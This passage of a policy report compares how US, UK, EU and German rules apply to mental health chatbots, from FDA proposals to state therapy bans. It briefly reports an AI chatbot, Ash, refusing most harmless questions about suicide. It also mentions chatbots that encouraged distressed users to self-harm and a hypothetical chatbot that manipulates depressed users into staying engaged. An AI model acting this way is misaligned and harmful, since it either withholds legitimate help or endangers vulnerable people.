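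Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute said that self-guided tools and prescription digital therapeutics generally save money, while products that combine software with human care increase total spending. Torous objected that many of the underlying trials used waitlists or inactive controls, and Pearson agreed that the concern was valid.

### The November 2025 advisory committee

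The committee met to advise FDA on generative mental health devices. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting wouldn't focus on broadly available AI tools. Several speakers discussed ChatGPT and similar products anyway, but FDA asked the committee only about products with a medical purpose. The committee's advice therefore doesn't cover most of the chatbots people use for emotional support.

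FDA asked the committee to imagine a prescription chatbot for adults aged 22 and over with major depressive disorder who aren't in therapy. The patient has refused a therapist but is willing to try software at home. Committee members saw benefits, including shorter waits and better access in rural areas. They also wanted a clinician to check for other causes of the symptoms before treatment began, such as substance use or a metabolic condition, and to agree on a plan with the patient in case things got worse. They discussed a button in the app that would connect the patient to further help with one tap.

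FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records the committee's view that waitlists "may not be ideal controls". Members also wanted trials to do the following:

- include patients like those who would use the product, with as few exclusions as possible
- measure daily functioning as well as PHQ-9 scores
- report how often the chatbot misses a safety problem
- start with clinicians overseeing the chatbot before testing it with less supervision

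None of the trials of purpose-built chatbots described earlier fully meets this standard, mostly because they had weak control groups or excluded people at risk. A company couldn't fix the second problem just by admitting everyone, because people at risk have the most to gain from a safe chatbot but are also the most vulnerable to an unsafe one. Gradually reducing supervision is a sensible way to include them.

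FDA then made its hypothetical product more independent in three steps. First, people with a diagnosis could buy it without a prescription. Next, it would diagnose depression itself. Finally, it would diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness in people who had never seen a clinician. The committee grew more concerned at each step. Members were more comfortable with its use for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression, and doubted that current systems could reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidality. For anyone aged 21 or under, they wanted large trials run by specialists and were strongly uncomfortable with use without a clinician's supervision.

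Therabot's developer, Nicholas Jacobson, warned against strict rules that tie a chatbot to one diagnosis or a prescription. He argued that they would suit patients badly, since many have several conditions at once, and that people were already using unregulated models. If an authorised chatbot requires a doctor's appointment and ChatGPT doesn't, some people will choose ChatGPT. The committee's caution makes sense for a product that promises treatment, but the benefits of that caution depend partly on what people would use instead.

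### The August 2026 discussion paper

FDA published a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 about medical devices that use generative AI, whether or not they are for mental health. The agency asked the public 26 questions and took comments until 19 October. The paper isn't guidance and doesn't change policy, according to *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA page that introduces it.

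The paper includes a grid for assessing risk. One axis measures how independently the software acts, from giving neutral information to taking action with no supervision. The other measures how much harm could follow from a wrong output. Innolitics reproduces some of FDA's examples:

| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises someone | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
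| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

On this grid, a chatbot that explains a breathing exercise would probably be low risk. One that tells a suicidal person whether to go to the hospital would be high risk, even though it only gives advice. The FDA would judge how directive the advice is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make it less directive. The risk may also be higher when the user is a patient, who is less able than a clinician to spot a mistake.

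A single conversation can move from one part of the grid to another. Someone might ask what antidepressants do, then describe side effects, and 20 messages later get advice to stop taking the medication. For this reason, FDA is considering how to assess whole conversations. It also counts unnecessary escalation as a harm, so a chatbot couldn't score well on safety by sending everyone to an emergency department.

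#### Testing chatbots like clinicians

FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A company would first run its product through standard tests of clinical knowledge, safety, communication and other skills. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the software on past patients' messages, having actors play patients, or conducting a clinical trial. Excessive refusal would count as a failure. Ash, which declined most harmless questions about suicide in Stamatis and colleagues' test, might do badly unless such questions were outside its intended scope.

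The FDA might not require a clinical trial in every case. For a product that summarises medical records, comparing its summaries with the records may be enough. That kind of check probably isn't enough for psychotherapy, because Limbic's studies suggest that a well-conducted session doesn't guarantee recovery. A company that wants to claim its chatbot treats depression should have to show that patients' depression improves.

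#### Less proof before sale, more monitoring after

FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the original tests regularly, have clinicians review samples of conversations and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that earns money by helping companies get devices authorised, supports this, arguing that a trial before sale tests one version of a model, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Its point about versions is sound, because the general assistants in the trials described earlier quickly became outdated.

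Monitoring is a poor substitute for evidence that a treatment works, though. Reviewers who read the conversations can see that a chatbot has started missing suicidal messages, but they can't easily tell whether patients recovered because of the chatbot or would have recovered anyway. Abrams wanted companies to deal with changing behaviour before authorisation, and Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed FDA could keep up with products that change constantly. Lenz (2026) adds in *Regulating a Moving Target* that FDA has offered a similar exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The monitoring proposals may also need new legal powers.

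#### Files on foundation models

Many purpose-built chatbots run on another company's foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt for particular uses. The FDA would evaluate the finished product as patients use it, not the foundation model alone. But a small company may not know what data its supplier used to train the model or when the supplier will change it.

As a solution, FDA suggests that a model developer such as OpenAI could voluntarily submit a confidential file on a model's training data, known failures in health care and policy for announcing updates. Chatbot makers could then refer to the file in their own applications to FDA, with the developer's permission. Submitting a file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each chatbot's maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). FDA recognises that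 developers have little incentive to disclose this information. Those that want medical companies as customers might do so to make their models easier to build on.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA's discussion paper leaves open which generative products are devices. The maker of a general assistant therefore learns little from the grid, however risky the assistant's conversations may be. Formal policy could take months or years. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and important guidance came years after that. On 20 November 2026, a month after comments closed, GAO still listed evolving regulation among the challenges for mental health chatbots.

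### TEMPO and Limbic's Unpacked

FDA has allowed one AI therapy service to reach patients without authorisation. Its Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot covers digital devices for certain long-term conditions, including depression. Participating companies can ask FDA not to enforce some requirements, including authorisation before sale, while they collect data on how their products perform. FDA limits the pilot to devices that don't present a potential for serious risk, and plans to choose up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas.

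By 21 August 2026 FDA had chosen four companies, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Two work in mental health. SonderMind is offering an app for adults aged 22 and over with moderate depression or anxiety, for use alongside therapy or medication. MedTech Dive reports that the app isn't suitable for people experiencing suicidality, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder.

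The other is Limbic, which runs a supervised telephone service called Unpacked. An AI voice agent gives patients 20-minute sessions of CBT. Patients must be on Medicare, have clinically significant depression or anxiety and take part in a Medicare payment programme called ACCESS. They must also speak English and have no excluding conditions, such as suicidal thoughts or psychosis. The service works on a landline, so older people who don't use apps can use it. Limbic waives the patient's share of the cost.

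According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, clinicians in Limbic's own medical group review each patient's progress and session content, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over treatment. City AM reports that the clinician follows an established emergency procedure if a patient is at immediate risk. The rollout was due to begin on 27 August.

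The protection this provides depends on how many patients each clinician supervises. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, says the service can "massively increase" the number of patients his team supports. A clinician with 50 patients could read much of what they say, but one with 2,000 would have to rely mostly on alerts. At the advisory committee, Dr Liran asked how to stop companies from meeting a requirement for human oversight with too few staff. Chase Chick, whose company Gray Sky AI uses licensed counsellors, replied that regulations should require enough counsellors for the number of users.

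#### How ACCESS pays

Medicare normally pays clinicians for the services they provide. Its ten-year ACCESS programme ties payment to patients' results, so Limbic takes on some of the financial risk if patients don't improve. Harper told Fierce Healthcare that the rates are fairly low, which favours companies that can treat many patients with few staff. Medicare will also publish participants' results in a public directory, adjusted for patients' risk.

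Paying for results gives Limbic a reason to help patients recover rather than keep them talking. But patients who enrol when their symptoms are bad often improve without effective treatment, as the waitlist group in the Therabot trial did. If Unpacked's patients improved by the same amount, Medicare might see a good result even if the therapy had done nothing. Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start would help compare providers, but it wouldn't show how much patients would have improved without one.

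#### Why TEMPO isn't authorisation

The FDA has agreed not to enforce certain rules against Limbic, but it hasn't found that Unpacked is safe and effective. Limbic submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies, to join the pilot. That is a meaningful check, but companies seeking authorisation must prove that their product is safe and effective for a particular use. The exemption also applies only when Unpacked is part of care under ACCESS, so Limbic couldn't rely on it to sell the same service to the general public as a treatment for depression.

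McDermott's *FDA launches TEMPO pilot* explains that participants must share their data with FDA and later apply for authorisation. Unpacked's data could show how often patients finish treatment, how many get worse and whether clinicians respond to alerts in time. To find out how much of any improvement comes from the AI sessions, Limbic would need a comparison group, such as patients randomly assigned to the same clinicians and number of telephone calls, but without the CBT.

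## Medical device rules in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Regulators in the United Kingdom and the European Union, like those in the United States, first consider the purpose a maker gives its product. But British guidance puts more weight on how people actually use an app, and EU law puts most mental health software in a class that needs outside review before sale. A chatbot that treats depression may need that review to be sold in the EU, but its maker can often certify it alone in Great Britain.

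### Purpose and functionality in British guidance

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Under MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*, guidance that the agency last revised in July 2026, software is a device if it passes two tests:

1. **Medical purpose.** The software performs a clinical task, such as diagnosis, monitoring, treatment or prevention. It does so for a mental health condition, or for symptoms serious enough to be diagnosable or clinically relevant.
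2. **Functionality.** The software does more than store or pass on information, show fixed content or make a calculation that users can easily check.

A library of ten fixed lessons about depression fails the second test because choosing a lesson is like choosing a chapter in a book. Personalised replies and the use of AI both count as high functionality, so almost any modern chatbot passes, and the result depends on its purpose.

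Whether an app has a medical purpose can depend on a few words in the maker's description. An app intended only for poor sleep below clinical levels has no medical purpose. It does have one if the maker adds that the poor sleep may be part of insomnia or depression, or claims that better sleep can prevent depression. An app that reduces stress in people with epilepsy also has a medical purpose, because its users already have a diagnosis.

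The MHRA can also infer a medical purpose that the maker never states, including from how other people use the product. For example, if family doctors regularly recommend an app to patients with moderate depression, the maker must either follow device law or make sure that the recommendations stop, even if the app's website promises only better well-being. Including the PHQ-9 in an app and letting people continue whatever they score is also evidence of a medical purpose.

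### Why a therapy app can face less scrutiny than an intake tool

Devices fall into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. The maker of a Class I device certifies it and registers it with the MHRA. An independent organisation must first review any device in Class IIa or above.

Great Britain still classifies software under rules from an old EU directive. Diagnostic software is in Class IIa if it makes a diagnosis or supplies decisive information for one. Therapeutic devices are in Class IIa if they deliver energy to the body, as a brain stimulator does. A chatbot does not deliver energy, so one that treats depression without diagnosing it would probably be in Class I. A chatbot that only asks questions before a therapist's appointment can be in a higher class if it supplies decisive information for a diagnosis.

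Northern Ireland follows the stricter EU regulation, which narrows the gap between British and EU rules. Many app stores have a single listing for the whole UK, so the MHRA tells makers who use these stores to comply with both sets of rules. A chatbot on a website for customers in Great Britain does not have to meet both.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent panel that the MHRA set up, found that many makers place their own AI products in Class I, which leaves the risks and benefits to patients poorly understood, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

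### Limbic Access in the NHS

Limbic Access, from the company behind Limbic Care, is a chatbot that people use when they refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies. It collects contact details, symptoms and PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores, then writes a report for the clinician with a risk level and likely diagnoses. In January 2023, the company announced that Limbic Access had received Class IIa certification, which it called a world first for a mental health chatbot (Carrington, 2023, *AI mental health chatbot that predicts disorders becomes first in world*).

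Limbic Access is an intake tool that doesn't provide treatment, and a clinician still carries out the assessment, so its certificate is not evidence that a chatbot can deliver therapy. Wysa's similar tool is only in Class I, probably because it gathers and summarises answers without predicting a disorder.

The company says Limbic Access predicts disorders with 93% accuracy, but a high accuracy figure can make such a tool seem better than it is. If 5% of patients had post-traumatic stress disorder, a program that always ruled it out would be right about that disorder 95% of the time.

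The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. Its early value assessments allow promising products into the NHS while their makers collect better evidence. In 2023 NICE recommended several clinician-supported online therapies for depression and anxiety this way. NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) allows Limbic Access and Wysa's tool to be used for three years on similar terms. By 2025 about 40% of Talking Therapies services were using Limbic Access.

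The financial bar was low. Limbic charges between £4.20 and £6.59 per referral. NICE worked with a value of £20,000 for a year in full health, so a gain of 0.0003 years per referral would roughly cover the fee:

$$0.0003 \times £20{,}000 = £6$$

That is about two and a half hours in full health. But the calculation leaves out training and safety checks, and the evidence of any gain was weak. One study found that Limbic Access saved 12.7 minutes per assessment. However, most of the evidence came from the companies or from researchers with ties to them, and few studies compared referrals with and without the tools. Clinical experts and patients also worried that an algorithm's selection of information could lead clinicians to a wrong diagnosis.

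NICE did not assess the diagnoses that Limbic Access suggests, because NHS policy requires a clinician to assess the patient before anyone assigns a diagnostic label. Its review therefore left out the function that best explains the product's higher device class. According to NICE's *Draft Guidance Themed Comments*, NHS England had called the draft "disappointing" for not assessing the issue that most concerned NHS England, and said the NHS might not recognise the guidance.

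### British positions on general assistants

The MHRA has not said whether ChatGPT is a medical device when people use it as a therapist. Its *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (23 November 2026) repeats the estimate that 37% of adults have used a chatbot for mental health or well-being, but says only that some of these chatbots may be devices and others may not. The guidance on inferred purpose could support regulating general assistants, since it tells makers to monitor how people use their products. But its examples are all products designed or promoted for health, so it is a weak basis for regulating assistants that people also use for other things.

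For now, British authorities mostly advise users. Claire Murdoch, NHS England's mental health director, warned in 2025 against relying on chatbots such as ChatGPT for therapy. In January 2026, the MHRA published resources to help people choose mental health tools (Law, 2026, *New MHRA resources prompt clarity on use of digital mental health tools*). The agency suggests checking what a product claims to do, whom it is for and what evidence supports it. This works for an app that makes mental health claims, but someone using a general assistant would find no such claim to check.

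The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) has asked the UK government to distinguish more clearly between tools for clinical care and those the public uses on its own. BACP's *Our call for clearer AI regulation in mental health* cites a survey in which 28% of therapists had noticed clients getting unhelpful advice from tools such as ChatGPT. The survey can't show how often such advice is bad, because therapists would seldom hear about advice that worked well enough that someone didn't seek therapy.

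Adding a health feature to a general AI assistant can raise the question of whether medical device law applies, even if the assistant alone had not raised it. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives advice based on a person's medical records, in the United States. Pye (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* that the company held it back from the UK and EU while it worked on compliance. People in the UK could still describe their symptoms to the ordinary ChatGPT.

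British law is likely to change. In September 2026 the National Commission recommended staged authorisation, in which a new model would start under close supervision and get fuller authorisation once it had performed safely. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to learner drivers' L-plates. The commission also wanted continuous monitoring, fines and a clearer definition of a medical device. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). For general assistants, the new definition matters most, because staged authorisation only helps with products that the law already covers.

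The MHRA and NICE are also running a sandbox where developers and regulators test ways to evaluate mental health AI. A planned British standard will cover control groups and follow-up periods in trials (MHRA, 2026), which were two of the main weaknesses in the trials of Therabot and Ash.

### Rule 11 in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also begins with intended purpose, which it takes from the maker's label, instructions and advertising. Its list of medical purposes is slightly longer than the British one and includes predicting a disease. Software that qualifies as a device then gets its class mainly from Rule 11:

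| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Informing decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, where a decision could cause serious deterioration in health | IIb |
| The same, where a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Other software, apart from some that monitors the body | I |

The MHRA takes this to put almost all mental health software that qualifies as a device in Class IIa or higher. A chatbot for depression could be in a higher class, since bad advice to a suicidal person might contribute to a death. Rule 22 also puts a therapeutic device in Class III if its own diagnostic function largely determines the patient's treatment. EU guidance gives the example of cognitive therapy software that adapts its treatment of depression in response to its own diagnostic feedback, which is close to what an advanced therapy chatbot would do.

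Before selling a Class IIa product, the maker needs a quality management system, technical documentation and a clinical evaluation, and an independent notified body reviews all three. The clinical evaluation is a structured case that the evidence supports the product's claims. Class IIa products don't automatically need a randomised trial, although Class III products normally need a clinical investigation. Once the Class IIa product is on sale, the maker must report serious incidents and update its safety report at least every two years. The notified body must approve major changes to products in either class.

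In December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Rule 11 so that more software could stay in the lower classes.

### How Germany pays for health apps

Passing device review allows a company to sell its app but doesn't get anyone to pay for it. Germany has a separate route for that. Doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe a digital health application, or DiGA, and public health insurers must cover it. An app gets onto the list in these steps:

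1. The maker applies to the federal device regulator, BfArM, which has three months to decide.
2. If a comparative study already shows a benefit, BfArM lists the app permanently. If the maker has only promising early data and a plan for a study, the app can get a provisional listing for a year, which BfArM can extend by up to another year.
3. Insurers pay from the start. The maker sets the price for the first year and then negotiates it with the insurers' national association.
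4. If the study fails to show a benefit, BfArM removes the app.

The benefit can be better health or better care, such as easier access to treatment. Deprexis, a scripted program for depression, has a permanent listing.

This lets patients use a promising app early, but insurers may pay for two years for one that turns out not to work. The evidence can also be fairly weak, since the rules allow a comparison with people who get no treatment. A waitlist trial like Therabot's might be enough if the developers could show that its results applied to care in Germany.

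Class I and IIa apps can use the provisional route. Class IIb apps have been eligible for listing since 2024, but their makers must first prove a medical benefit. Class III apps are not eligible, so a chatbot that Rule 22 places in Class III would lose access to this funding.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act applies in addition to device law. An AI product that needs a notified body's review as a medical device is also "high-risk" under the Act. Its maker must manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of its training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Much of this overlaps with device law, but the Act is more specific about training data.

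These duties have not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, including medical devices. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, the deadline is 2 December 2027. One of these uses is recognising emotions from biometric data such as a person's voice. The earlier deadline could therefore apply to an AI telephone therapist that inferred sadness from someone's tone, but not to one that relied only on their words.

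Under the EU AI Act, a general assistant with no medical purpose isn't high-risk just because people confide in it. Its developer must still make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban could cover a chatbot that manipulates a severely depressed user into continuing to use it, but probably not one that mistakenly gives a bad response to a suicidal message.

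### Regulating a chatbot by what it does

Stephen Gilbert, who studies medical device regulation in Dresden, and his colleagues argue in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer et al., 2025) that language models with therapy-like functions should be regulated as medical devices, however they are labelled. They point out that these models often imitate therapists without any oversight, and they cite documented harms, including suicides.

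Their approach would stop companies from avoiding review simply by making weaker claims, which American law also allows.

EU case law makes it harder to regulate general assistants as medical devices. In *Brain Products* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a system for recording electrical activity in the brain is a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. A therapy-like conversation is easier to explain as non-medical than a brain recording is, so regulators would probably need new legislation to cover general assistants that make no health claims.

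Therapy-like functions are also hard to identify. "What do you think would happen if you went?" is a standard question in CBT, but a friend might also ask it about a party. If asking one such question were enough to make software a medical device, a general assistant would become one partway through a conversation.

A narrower rule, covering only chatbots that present themselves as therapists or deliver a course of treatment over repeated sessions, could avoid most of this. It would require review of Character.AI's psychologist chatbot but not of an assistant that helps someone after a bad day. However, it would do nothing about an ordinary assistant that responds dangerously to a suicidal user, the kind of harm Ostermann and colleagues cite.

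### One app and one assistant

Suppose one company sells an app that gives adults CBT for moderate depression but doesn't diagnose them, and another offers a general assistant with no health claims. Under current rules, their makers would probably face these requirements:

| | CBT app for depression | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| United States | FDA authorisation, probably through De Novo | No device review |
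| Great Britain | Class I: the maker certifies and registers it | No device review, unless the MHRA infers a medical purpose |
| EU and Northern Ireland | Class IIa or higher: outside review and a clinical evaluation | No device review |
| German public insurance | Comparative evidence of benefit, possibly after a provisional listing | Not eligible |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties from August 2028, and telling users it is AI | Telling users it is AI, plus duties for the underlying model |

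If the second company advertised a "therapist mode" for depression, that mode would need to meet the requirements in the first column.

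## American laws on who may offer or advertise therapy

Each American state decides who may practise therapy and who may use titles such as psychologist or counsellor. Someone who treats patients without a required licence breaks the law even if the patients get better. Since 2025, several states have applied this principle to chatbots. Medical device law depends on what a product is for, so a company can avoid FDA review by promising only "support", but it may still break the law in Illinois.

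*5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, which followed Illinois and Nevada. Utah had already allowed mental health chatbots under certain rules.

| State | Main rule | Enforcement | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Nobody may offer therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | State licensing department; up to $10,000 per violation | August 2025 |
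| Maine | Much the same | Unfair trade practice law | July 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Much the same, with more exemptions | State health office can investigate; no stated fine for offering therapy | June 2026 |
| Vermont | Much the same, but for companies and other entities only | Attorney General and private lawsuits | June 2026 |
| Nevada | No presenting AI as a mental health provider, and no AI "specifically programmed" to do a provider's work | State health division; up to $15,000 per violation | July 2025 |
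| Tennessee | No advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | Includes private lawsuits | July 2026 |
| Colorado | Limits on clinicians' use of AI and on claims about it | Licensing boards and consumer protection law | August 2026 |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots must follow disclosure, data and advertising rules | State consumer protection division; up to $2,500 per violation | May 2025 |

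January 2027, the date Becker's gives for Rhode Island, is when the state's separate law on companion chatbots takes effect, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026).

### Bans on offering therapy without a licence

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" makes this definition very broad, since companies sell meditation apps and self-help books for the same purpose. The Act exempts self-help and educational materials that don't purport to offer therapy, but leaves open whether a chatbot can count as self-help material. It also exempts religious counselling and peer support.

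Therapists in Illinois may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make treatment decisions by itself or "detect emotions or mental states". The last rule might prohibit therapists from using a risk classifier to check clients' messages for suicidal thinking, since that is a mental state.

The Act does not exempt FDA-authorised products. If FDA authorised a chatbot to treat depression without a clinician, the text of the Act would still prevent its maker from offering it in Illinois. The Act does not exempt clinical research either, although a later bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposes a limited exemption.

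The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) fixes several of these problems. It covers services that diagnose or treat, leaving out "improve", and has no rule against detecting emotions. It exempts approved research and tools that FDA has reviewed and cleared. Clinicians can let AI communicate therapeutically with patients they have agreed to treat, if the patients consent. They must supervise this use but aren't responsible for flaws in the vendor's design. However, the Act penalizes only breaches of confidentiality, so it's unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the main ban.

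Vermont's law has stronger enforcement. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a company that offers AI therapy violates the state's Consumer Protection Act, so the Attorney General or a harmed customer can sue. Clinicians may use AI, including FDA-authorised products, if they review and approve the services. The law defines mental health services as involving both therapeutic communication and therapeutic decisions, which are final decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A company could argue that its app only communicates and makes no such decisions, but this would be hard to argue for a system that chooses which CBT technique to use.

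### Limits on claims and design

Nevada's law, *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), prohibits companies from stating or implying that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, or calling it a therapist or counsellor. It also prohibits them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional care if a person provided it, even if their advertising makes only modest claims. An exemption for self-help products covers advertisements and statements about those products, but it might not cover the products themselves.

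The phrase "specifically programmed" in Nevada's rule fits scripted chatbots such as Woebot better than language models. Training a model on therapy transcripts would probably count as specific programming. But if OpenAI's work with clinicians on ChatGPT also counted, the rule would discourage safety work, just as a design-based test in device law could.

Tennessee regulates only what developers claim. Its law, which is less than a page long, forbids them to tell the public that an AI system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional" (LexBlog, 2026). Under this law alone, a company could sell a full course of CBT by chatbot as long as it never claimed that the chatbot was, or could act as, such a professional.

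Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195* forbids wording, in an AI system's outputs or its advertising, that presents the system as providing psychotherapy or as equivalent to a licensed therapist. Covering outputs matters because a chatbot's outputs can include claims that its maker would never make. Companies also may not suggest that conversations with the system have the same kind of confidentiality as therapy. Becker's describes the law as a ban on therapy chatbots, but the bill's text is narrower.

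Colorado exempts wellness tools that don't diagnose or treat disorders and that clearly tell users they aren't a substitute for clinical care. It exempts FDA-authorised products on the same two conditions. The exemption for FDA-authorised products is therefore of little use to therapy chatbots, because a chatbot authorised to treat depression fails the first condition.

### Utah's alternative

Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) allows a chatbot to help people with mental health conditions, but requires it to disclose that it is AI before first use, after a week without use and whenever a user asks. The company may not sell users' messages, and may share health information only in limited circumstances. It also can't use what people type to target advertisements for anything except the chatbot itself, so someone who mentions that she can't sleep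 shouldn't be shown sleeping pills because of it.

Companies that adopt a compliant safety policy get a legal defence, according to ETO AGORA's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025). This gives them a reason to write down how they handle risks, though even a good policy doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will work well.

The law covers a chatbot if its conversations resemble confidential ones with a therapist and its supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. A general assistant could meet this definition even if its maker never advertises it for these uses, because many reasonable people believe that ChatGPT, for example, can help them manage anxiety.

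### Ash, ChatGPT and a supervised service

Consider Ash, ChatGPT when a user asks it to act as a therapist, and a clinician-supervised service like Limbic's Unpacked. The statutes would probably apply to them like this:

| State | Ash | ChatGPT acting as a therapist | Supervised AI therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Probably barred | Probably allowed | Barred |
| Rhode Island | Depends on whether it "treats" users | Probably allowed | Allowed with consent and an established clinician |
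| Vermont | Uncertain | Probably allowed | Allowed if a professional reviews and approves the services |
| Nevada | Probably barred | Probably allowed | Barred |
| Tennessee | Allowed without claims to be a professional | Same | Same |
| Colorado | Allowed as a wellness tool with a disclosure | Allowed, but its replies could break the rule on claims | Barred unless the clinician takes part live |
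| Utah | Allowed under the chatbot rules | May have to follow the same rules | May fall outside the rules if oversight is close |

Ash's legal position depends partly on whether regulators accept that it is a wellness tool, as Slingshot told FDA's advisory committee. In Rhode Island, the company's study reporting that users' depression fell could count as evidence that Ash treats people. The wellness label helps even less in Illinois, where services to improve mental health count as therapy. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people who downloaded Ash in Illinois got a message saying the law had banned Ash but not unregulated chatbots.

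ChatGPT is in a better position because OpenAI doesn't offer or advertise it as therapy. The Illinois ban covers providing therapy as well as advertising it, so a regulator could argue that ChatGPT provides therapy when a user asks for CBT. But the definition of therapy depends on what a service is for, and people use ChatGPT for many purposes. Nevada's rule on claims would cover a ChatGPT reply that began "As your therapist" only if OpenAI had knowingly caused or programmed it to say so. Colorado's rule has no such wording, so OpenAI might be at greater risk there.

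State laws place the most restrictions on AI therapy services supervised by a clinician, although these services have the most human oversight. Illinois doesn't let a therapist's AI communicate therapeutically with clients, and Nevada doesn't let clinicians use AI to provide care directly to patients. Maine has a similar restriction on clinicians, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Colorado requires the clinician, the client and the AI to interact in real time. Reviewing the conversation afterwards doesn't meet this requirement, so clinicians lose most of the time they might save by using AI. From January 2027, Colorado will also bar public and private insurers from paying for psychotherapy that an AI system performs, according to Manatt Health.

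A woman in Chicago can therefore practise CBT with ChatGPT unsupervised, but her psychologist can't offer her the same exercise through a chatbot and review the transcript.

### Why legislators wrote the laws this way

Illinois said its law was meant to protect patients from "unregulated and unqualified AI products" and to protect the jobs of the state's mental health workers, as quoted in National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). The second reason better explains the limits on supervised AI, since a therapist who uses AI is neither unregulated nor unqualified.

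Elsewhere, legislators were often worried about chatbots that their therapy laws barely cover. Representative Amy Kuhn proposed Maine's law to ensure that chatbots "such as ChatGPT" couldn't replace therapists, according to Maine House Democrats' *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used*. In a statement from Colorado House Democrats, Senator Judy Amabile cited lawsuits over deaths involving chatbots. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026), Senator Lori Urso also referred to distressed people whom chatbots had encouraged to harm themselves or failed to discourage from doing so.

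There is still a reasonable case for stricter rules on products that offer therapy. Someone who thinks a chatbot is treating her may stop looking for a therapist, and people venting to a general assistant are less likely to think that. Many purpose-built chatbots have also done badly in safety tests, so legislators had little reason to trust the category. Licensed therapists have duties that software doesn't, such as reporting suspected child abuse. Clinicians raised mandated reporting in comments to FDA, according to AGG's *Paranoid Android*. A state also can't sensibly require a licence for every comforting conversation.

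These arguments support rules against false claims and unsupervised treatment, but they don't justify banning a therapist from using a well-tested chatbot with a patient who agrees to it. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that Nevada's law could deny people a safe and effective treatment. The evidence for any chatbot isn't yet good enough to show how much Nevadans are losing, and a ban without a research exemption makes that evidence harder to collect.

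### Companion chatbot laws

Companion chatbot laws address the deaths that legislators cited more directly, because they apply to products not sold as therapy. New York and California passed the first such laws in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) counts fourteen more states that passed companion chatbot or similar laws in 2026, eight controlled by Republicans and six by Democrats.

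State companion chatbot laws generally cover chatbots that simulate a continuing human relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations and discussing the user's personal life. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that all the laws it reviewed require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They must make reasonable efforts to refer these users to help such as 988, the national crisis line. In Connecticut and Rhode Island, the protocol must also cover threats to others, and in Georgia and Washington it must include self-harm related to eating disorders.

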